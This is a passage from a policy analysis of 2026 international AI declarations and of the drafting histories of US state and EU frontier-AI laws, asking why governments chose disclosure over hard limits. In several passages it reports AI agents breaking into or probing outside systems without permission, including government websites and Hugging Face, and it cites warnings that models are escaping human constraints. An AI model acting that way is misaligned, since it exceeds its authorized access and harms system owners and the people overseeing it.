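President Trump spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the declaration. He said that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he promised to watch it closely. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes him as saying in the speech that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, want to stop that race.

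Trump's domestic policy that month was similar. He gathered leading technology executives to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further, telling the UN Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which is a hard limit either.

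Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the same week, and several members of Congress wanted Trump to use the visit to discuss AI. Senator Bernie Sanders urged him to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a smaller step, an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The visit does not appear to have produced a limit on frontier models.

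The United States and China had already agreed on one limit on AI. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement bans one use of AI, and both governments probably accepted it easily because neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine. A limit on training would require both to give up something they want. Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails for AI at an earlier summit in 2026, according to the Global Call's organisers.

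China's public position is more favourable to international rules than Trump's. The Global Call's organisers list Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. But they also list US Vice President JD Vance, so being on the list is weak evidence of what a government would sign. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Because *Qiushi* carries the party's authority, the essay suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, or at least want to be seen doing so. But China has joined neither the September declaration nor the one France organised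 in November.

### The Paris Call and the request for a global framework

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The first to sign were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI organisations.

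The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. It describes quick results on transparency, incident reporting and verification as urgent, but sets no deadline and no level of risk that every developer must stay below. In substance, it is an international version of the transparency laws, without their legal force.

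Macron went further in a message to a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, where he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If a government wrote that into law, accepting a voluntary declaration would become a condition of sale. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of the purchase.

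At the same summit, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

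His deadline falls almost a year after the Global Call's, and his request is less strict, since a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017.

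The Global Call has not produced an agreement, and with less than four weeks until its deadline, it almost certainly won't. Even the organisers' more modest goal looks out of reach. Neither the September declaration nor the Paris Call launches treaty negotiations, and in late November Guterres was still asking governments to "begin discussions". The UN panel's latest brief, published the day before the Barbados summit, was about helping countries build and test AI, not about which red lines can be verified.

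### Would states accept limits they cannot verify?

Sceptics of international red lines argue that a state will not accept them unless it can check that its rivals are complying. A government that stopped its own companies while another country secretly carried on would give up commercial and military advantages, and the dangerous system might still appear. Compute caps are hard to verify even though inspectors can look for chips, and capability limits are harder still because a capability leaves no visible trace in a data centre.

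The Global Call's organisers reply that enforcement could work at three levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license and audit developers, and an independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. They also point to arms treaties that hostile states signed during the Cold War, and argue that all governments share an interest in avoiding a disaster that crosses borders. Their reply outlines a proposed verification system, but it doesn't show that inspectors could find a forbidden capability in a model whose owner wanted to hide it.

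The OECD essay is more candid about whether developers can prove that their language models will stay within a red line: "probably they cannot". It proposes setting the required level of safety anyway and letting developers work out how to reach it, as nuclear regulators do. This is a defensible way to protect the public, but it makes the agreement much harder to sign, because a country with large AI companies would be promising to withhold models that those companies already sell.

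Another reply is that smaller countries can go ahead without the great powers, as they did with the treaty banning landmines. The comparison is weaker for AI because a country that joins the landmine treaty gives up its own mines, while most of the September declaration's signatories have no frontier developer to restrain. They could still put pressure on American and Chinese developers if enough of them followed Macron's suggestion and closed their markets to companies that ignored shared limits. That would affect what those companies sell more than what they train for their own use.

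The events of 2026 do not really test the verification objection, because governments never got far enough to negotiate over inspections, and a perfect inspection method would not have changed their positions. Trump rejected international control and said he wanted to win. He did not complain that China would cheat on a limit. The governments that were willing to act asked for testing and oversight, and did not propose a prohibition that would have needed verifying.

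Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants a domestic pause, said that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to one without an international agreement. As long as that agreement has to wait for verification, their argument delays domestic limits too. If anyone builds the shared tests and the verifying institution that the 20 countries asked for, that would remove part of the excuse for waiting.

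## What was removed from the bills that became law?

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that banned releasing frontier models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. Governor Hochul signed that bill after negotiating changes to it, and those changes deleted the ban three months later. The drafts in Illinois and the European Union do not appear to have contained a comparable ban.

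| Provision | Where it appeared | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on starting to train a model that poses an unreasonable risk | California's SB 1047, March 2024 | An Assembly committee's amendments deleted it in June 2024 |
| Auditor's certificate required before release | SB 1047, June 2024 | Missing from the final bill |
| Ban on releasing or using a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
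| Required ability to shut a model down | SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | Signed in December 2025, deleted in March 2026 |

### SB 1047 and the ban on training

Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The strictest rule in its early drafts applied before training. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the March text required a developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to first decide whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was one that would make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or autonomous crime, or a comparable threat to public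 safety.

A developer that could rule out such an ability certified this under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Other developers had to put safeguards in place, and they could not start the training run if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the ability to cause one of these harms.

This draft came closest to a capability red line, but it fell short because a developer could train a model with a hazardous capability if its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. The rule was in the bill when the Senate passed it 32 to 1.

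The ban on training was removed in the Assembly in June. The amended text, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), replaces it with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks. The committee did not separately explain this change, but it did explain why it abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, which developers had to claim before training. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a company cannot test a model it has not trained yet. The same difficulty leads some advocates of hard limits to prefer compute caps.

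The committee also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and wrote the whole bill in terms of "critical harm". It presented the change as a drafting fix, since the old definition of each term relied on the other, although it looks like the removal of a red line.

### SB 1047 and the ban on release

The committee's June amendments prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text had required developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model, and the committee worried that a developer could comply by merely trying not to release it.

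The committee also added something close to an approval regime run by private auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill replaced this with yearly audits from 2026 and a published report, so a developer could have released a model without a certificate.

Wiener amended the bill again in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments dropped a planned state division for frontier models and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also removed explicit mention of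 court orders to shut down or delete a model. A judge might still have ordered a shutdown, because courts could grant injunctions and any other relief they considered appropriate.

The ban on release stayed in the final text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Under that text, a developer may not release a covered model if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The June version used the phrase "can cause or enable", which is easier to prove than the final wording.

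The final ban was wider in another respect. The June version covered only commercial and public use, while the final one covered every use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company could therefore have broken it by using a dangerous model internally, for example to speed up its own research. The ban might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, though, because OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking part in a reasonable evaluation.

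Suppose the imaginary company's early tests suggest that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the March draft, the company could not have started training until its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under the final bill, it could have trained the model once it had a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. It could not have released the model while the risk remained unreasonable, but the bill did not define "unreasonable". The company would have judged the risk first, and a court might have had to decide whether it was right.

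No version of SB 1047 capped training compute, which is explicit in the June analysis. According to that analysis, the 10^26 threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any model at the time, so the ban would have applied only to future models.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

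Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and flexible enough to keep up. But he did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom does not discuss the ban on release or the shutdown requirement in his message. He may have disliked both, but his published reasons are mostly about which models a law should cover, and they would also apply to a disclosure law with the same threshold. The March draft would have partly met his objection, since it also covered models expected to perform as well as those above the compute threshold. By June, the bill covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train, and heavily fine-tuned versions of those models.

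### How SB 53 became narrower

Newsom then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its report in June 2025. SB 53, already in the legislature, had started as a bill on whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 before Wiener added the rules on frontier developers in July.

SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban, which would have prohibited many releases that posed a catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a transparency report that each large developer would publish with a new model. If releasing the model "would pose a catastrophic risk", the developer would have to explain why it was releasing it anyway.

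The committee made the July draft stricter. It compared a developer assessing itself to a student grading their own exam, and Wiener agreed to require yearly independent audits from 2030, which would give the auditing industry time to grow. He also agreed to make developers disclose whether they could shut down models they controlled, though the bill would not require them to have that ability. Developers would also have to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds they had set themselves. That notice would not have stopped a release, but officials would need similar information to enforce a red line.

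Most of these additions lasted about seven weeks. A second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main changes.

| | Before the September amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
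| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if it results in death or injury |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
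| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The amendments also overrode local regulation of frontier models and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The September analysis no longer lists the disclosure about shutdown, the report to the state when a model crosses a threshold, or the explanation for releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

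A few changes made the bill stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as one that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that to 50. The September version also required large developers to "comply with" their published frameworks.

FPF also notes that SB 1047 would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity and a shutdown capability before training began. SB 53 instead focuses on what developers do when they release a model, although it also covers some risks from internal use.

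SB 53 keeps SB 1047's duty of care only as a statement of principle. According to the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The findings explain why the legislature acted, but they create no duty that a court could enforce against a developer.

Newsom signed this version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It barely addresses his complaint about smaller models, because it uses the same compute threshold and reserves most duties for companies with large revenues. Three trade groups made this point in September, citing the working group's warning that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but only the legislature can change them. EU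 regulators, by contrast, may already consider test results, the number of users and other measures when they decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

### New York signed a ban and then deleted it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a shorter version of SB 1047's ban. Large developers could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, so FPF's description of the rule as strict liability is misleading. That term usually means a company is responsible for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The bill also limited responsibility to harms that were a probable consequence of the developer's activities and that the developer could reasonably have prevented.

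Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. National Law Review reports that the text she signed still contained the ban and a requirement for yearly independent audits. But a New York governor can negotiate substantial changes when signing a bill, and the legislature then passes them as a separate "chapter amendment". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the deal Hochul had reached, which moved the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent from the original $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

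At that point, neither Hochul's office nor the bill's sponsors had said publicly whether the amendment would keep the audits.

The amendment, S8828, became law on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the ban on deployment and the audits. In the amended statute, the filing condition is the only remaining bar to developing or deploying a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

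For a little over three months, New York had a signed statute with a general ban on deploying dangerous frontier models. Articles from that winter that describe the ban as part of the law quote the December text correctly but are now out of date.

### Illinois started from the finished template

SB 315 has almost no drafting history as an AI bill. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists it as introduced on 24 January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". Illinois legislators routinely introduce bills with titles like this as placeholders that make a trivial technical change, then replace the text when they need a bill for another purpose. The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

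Supporters of the Illinois bill announced its new content on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The legislature finished work on it eight days later. The bill followed the New York and California laws, both of which had already lost or left out a ban on release.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summary of the version that passed lists a published framework, transparency reports and yearly independent audits. It lists no ban on release, training or any capability. Another bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, also relied on publication, incident reports and fines, and it went back to a committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315. The audits make Illinois's law stricter than the two laws it was modeled on, so the legislature added requirements to the template rather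 than removing a hard limit from it.

### The European Union added its model rules late

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, were added to the AI Act after it was first proposed. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use and banned a short list of practices, but it had no separate chapter for general-purpose models.

The member states added general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the Commission to settle the detailed requirements later. The European Parliament's proposed version of June 2023 went further, requiring developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and to document any they could not mitigate. The duty to document those risks implies that a developer could go ahead with some risk remaining.

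In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, with basic duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. They added the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the EU AI Act to identify this second group.

None of the three institutions' official positions capped compute or prohibited any capability for general-purpose models. Their main disputes over prohibitions were about uses of AI, especially live facial recognition by the police. Negotiators kept the Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

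The Code of Practice went through three published drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July. None of the drafts set a common ceiling on compute or capability, and all of them left developers to define which risks they would not accept. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, and some may have asked for a common ceiling. Proposals made in meetings or unpublished comments are much harder to trace than amendments to an American bill, so the evidence about the Code is weaker than that about SB 1047.

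### Broad risk standards, and no compute caps

The California and New York bans were both broad risk standards. A developer would have had to judge how likely its model was to contribute to a catastrophe, given its safeguards. Neither ban forbade a named ability, such as self-replication, or set a test score that a model must not reach. A broad standard can cover dangers that a list of red lines might omit, but it leaves a company less certain whether a particular release is legal.

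Both bans passed their state legislatures, but California's governor vetoed one and the other was removed in negotiations with New York's governor. Legislators themselves removed SB 1047's ban on training while the bill was in committee. It was the only one of these provisions that could have stopped a company from creating a dangerous model.

None of the drafts contains a compute cap. The compute figures in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's AI Act only determine which models or developers the rules cover. The legislatures of California and New York were willing to ban the release of a dangerous model, but there is no sign that either considered limiting the size of models.

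## Why have governments chosen disclosure over limits?

The legislatures of California and New York both voted to ban the release of dangerous models, but both states ended up with disclosure laws. The usual explanations are that governments knew too little to set limits, that developers fought them, that policymakers feared falling behind China, that American states doubted their own authority, that the harm was still hypothetical, and that clear limits are hard to write. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, and the events of 2026 count against some of them.

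### Too little evidence to set a limit

The working group that Newsom set up around the time of his veto made this argument in June 2025, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report starts from the wide disagreement among experts. Some think AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of control are decades away, while others think harm on that scale could come within months. Developers know the most about their own models but publish little of what they know. On a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about measures to reduce them.

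The group therefore recommends policies that produce evidence, such as published safety practices, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Governments could then judge whether they need to do more to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. On this view, legislatures in 2025 didn't have enough evidence to know where to set a hard limit.

The group is not arguing against hard limits as such, and it takes no position on any bill. It praises building codes, which cap the height of a stair at 7.5 inches without preventing people from building homes. It also says governments need not wait for harm before acting, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It warns that transparency is not enough unless someone independent checks what companies publish.

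If lawmakers avoided limits mainly because they lacked information, their laws would require all the information needed to set limits later. SB 53 does this only in part, because the final version omits the audits and threshold notices that were in an earlier draft. Illinois fits this explanation better because its legislature added audits.

### The case for disclosure as the better policy

Some people think disclosure is the right rule for now, even if a government could pass something stricter. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, calls SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. The field has no agreed standard for dangerous behaviour, so a technical limit written today would be partly arbitrary. Disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives the state data to write better rules later, based on demonstrated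 risks.

The strongest argument for disclosure is that a mistaken reporting rule does less harm than a mistaken cap. Any fixed compute figure goes out of date as algorithms improve, and Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. An outdated reporting threshold would miss some models and require some unnecessary paperwork, whereas an outdated cap would ban an inefficient model while allowing an equally capable one trained with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues add that mistakes in early rules are worrying because early choices tend to stick. For example, the internet's first protocols assumed a small, trusted community, and the security flaws that followed were very hard to remove.

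This is a good argument against a fixed compute cap. It is much weaker against audits or giving officials time to examine a model before release, because both would produce the information defenders of disclosure want. It also holds only if the first serious mistakes are small enough to learn from. Bommasani and colleagues quote the opposite worry, that a sudden leap in capabilities could make the risk impossible to reduce by the time the evidence arrives.

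Reason Foundation is concerned that the law's quarterly risk summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed, could become a formality. If that happens, it expects that legislators may turn to "heavier tools".

### Developers fought limits and accepted disclosure

If company resistance explains the laws, the laws should require roughly what companies already do, and lawmakers should have dropped the provisions that companies dislike. California's history fits this explanation well. Most of the leading developers had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 made that promise a legal duty. Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure to be cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The laws added measures such as fines, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but they did not require any company to give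 up a model.

The companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to Wiener in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should lead on frontier AI. Anthropic had asked in July for several changes, including dropping the planned state division and limiting penalties before any harm occurred. Wiener made many of them, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So Anthropic, the developer most sympathetic to regulation, helped weaken the bill but was willing to accept the ban on release that remained. It endorsed SB 53 a year later.

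Lobbying has grown quickly since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

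Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These totals do not measure opposition to regulation, because Anthropic wants stronger safeguards than most of its rivals do and presumably spent some of that money asking for them.

The sums in election campaigns are larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave before the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national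 rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

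This election money is unlikely to explain the laws, because Leading the Future launched only in August 2025, eleven months after the veto of SB 1047 and a year after the EU's AI Act came into force. It could have influenced Hochul's negotiations that winter, though there is no direct evidence that it did. In November, the industry lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, similarly concludes that the $250 million the two industries spent was not very effective, though most of that came from crypto. Legislators may still fear becoming the target of an $8 million campaign.

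The amendments to the California bills are better evidence of industry influence than the campaign money, because the committee recorded what changed and why.

### Fear of falling behind China

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If this fear were decisive, national governments, which are responsible for national security, should resist limits more than states do. This has happened in the United States, where state legislatures passed bans on release and Congress has passed no comparable law.

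But the same fear produced the strictest limit that any American official has placed on a frontier model. When Lutnick blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, he said he worried that military intelligence services in China and elsewhere would use them. Rivalry with China therefore seems to make Washington willing to restrict who gets a model but reluctant to restrict how fast American companies build the next one.

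### States without the power or the staff

American states have particular reasons for caution. Bommasani and colleagues point out that computing crosses state borders easily, unlike the buildings, pesticides and seat belts that a state can regulate within its own territory. Even disclosure carries some legal risk, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

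States also lack specialists. California sends its incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York put its new office inside a financial regulator. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects government agencies in general to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems. A state can run a filing requirement with very few such people, but an approval regime would need many.

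Still, neither problem stopped the legislatures from passing their bans. The bans left enforcement to attorneys general and the courts, so they did not need a specialist agency, although a court would have needed expert witnesses. In September 2026, Florida tried to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At least one state evidently thinks its authority extends to a developer in California. Doubts about state power also don't explain why Congress has not used its clear authority over interstate commerce to limit frontier AI.

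### Hypothetical harms and unclear lines

When California debated SB 1047, no AI system was known to have broken into a company without a person directing it. Legislators had to weigh definite costs to a local industry against a disaster that might never happen. If that held them back, we would expect limits to follow once the harm becomes real. The EU's ban on nudification apps fits this pattern, since the apps already had victims.

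The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of the theory. In September, after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases of models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. California responded roughly as the theory predicts, with Newsom's order and then his proposal for emergency shutdowns. Congress did not, but the incidents had done little lasting damage, and a worse one might have changed more votes.

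The difficulty of writing a clear rule also only partly explains why governments chose disclosure. Lorica asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without an enforceable definition, he is not sure what such a ban would prohibit. This is a serious objection to many capability red lines, but legislators passed both state bans even though they depended on a vaguer phrase, "unreasonable risk".

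A compute cap, by contrast, is the easiest limit to write, yet no state bill included one. Few policy experts trust compute caps, because they don't target the danger well. Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter, partly because it doesn't reflect how people will use a model. Limits that address the danger more directly are hard to define and test.

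### The blocked bill and the voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have given the government access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. It would also have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. The bill would have required developers to have safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

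Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, so the outcome does not show how the Senate would have voted. Republicans were also divided. Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article the same day. But senators had no agreed alternative ready. A bipartisan draft earlier that month would have overridden state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the 29th (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

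Also on the 29th, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. According to Roll Call, the signatories accepted in the text that writing these promises into law could be sensible later. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

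Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk. He objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that the United States is in an economic and ideological race with China. He also warned against legislating hastily, but he did not argue that the Senate knew too little. The information-first argument gives little reason to block the bill, because the 45 days of access would have produced the kind of evidence that argument calls for.

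Company resistance to rules also doesn't fully explain the episode. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. A week later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. A company that really wants to slow down would be safer under a statute that binds everyone than under a pledge made with its rivals. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, gave the best reason not to rely on pledges when he asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

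Warner's bill was fairly modest. Trump's executive order in June had already invited companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access. The bill would have made that access mandatory and longer, and the board's standards could have become hard limits, depending on what they required. If Congress could not quickly pass this bill after a month of break-ins, a compute cap would have had no chance.

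### Why public support has not produced limits

Polls show that Americans want more control over AI, but their support is clearer for control in general than for any particular limit. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 64 percent favoured delaying superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That condition makes the proposal easy to accept, since few people would favour building something unsafe.

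*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which suggests that voters care less about that competition than Trump and Cruz do.

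The same month, 73 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician could satisfy most of these people with audits and testing. None of these figures measures support for a ceiling on compute or a ban on a specific capability.

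Public opinion on AI has also hardened since legislators wrote the first bills. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. With opinion divided this way, the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047 did not clearly go against what voters wanted.

By 2026 a politician who opposed all AI regulation was defying voters, but they had no easy way to respond. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), so the issue gives them little reason to switch parties. They could vote directly on AI data centres, and in November they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People can see a data centre, it affects their electricity and water, and a local vote can stop it.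 Limiting a training run, which has no neighbours to object to it, takes a bill that must get past committees, a president and sometimes a single senator.

Money may widen this gap. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", because Public First spent $15 million on Bores. But the gap probably exists mainly because public concern rose faster than Congress works. The members elected in November do not take their seats until January 2027.

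### Which explanations also fit Europe

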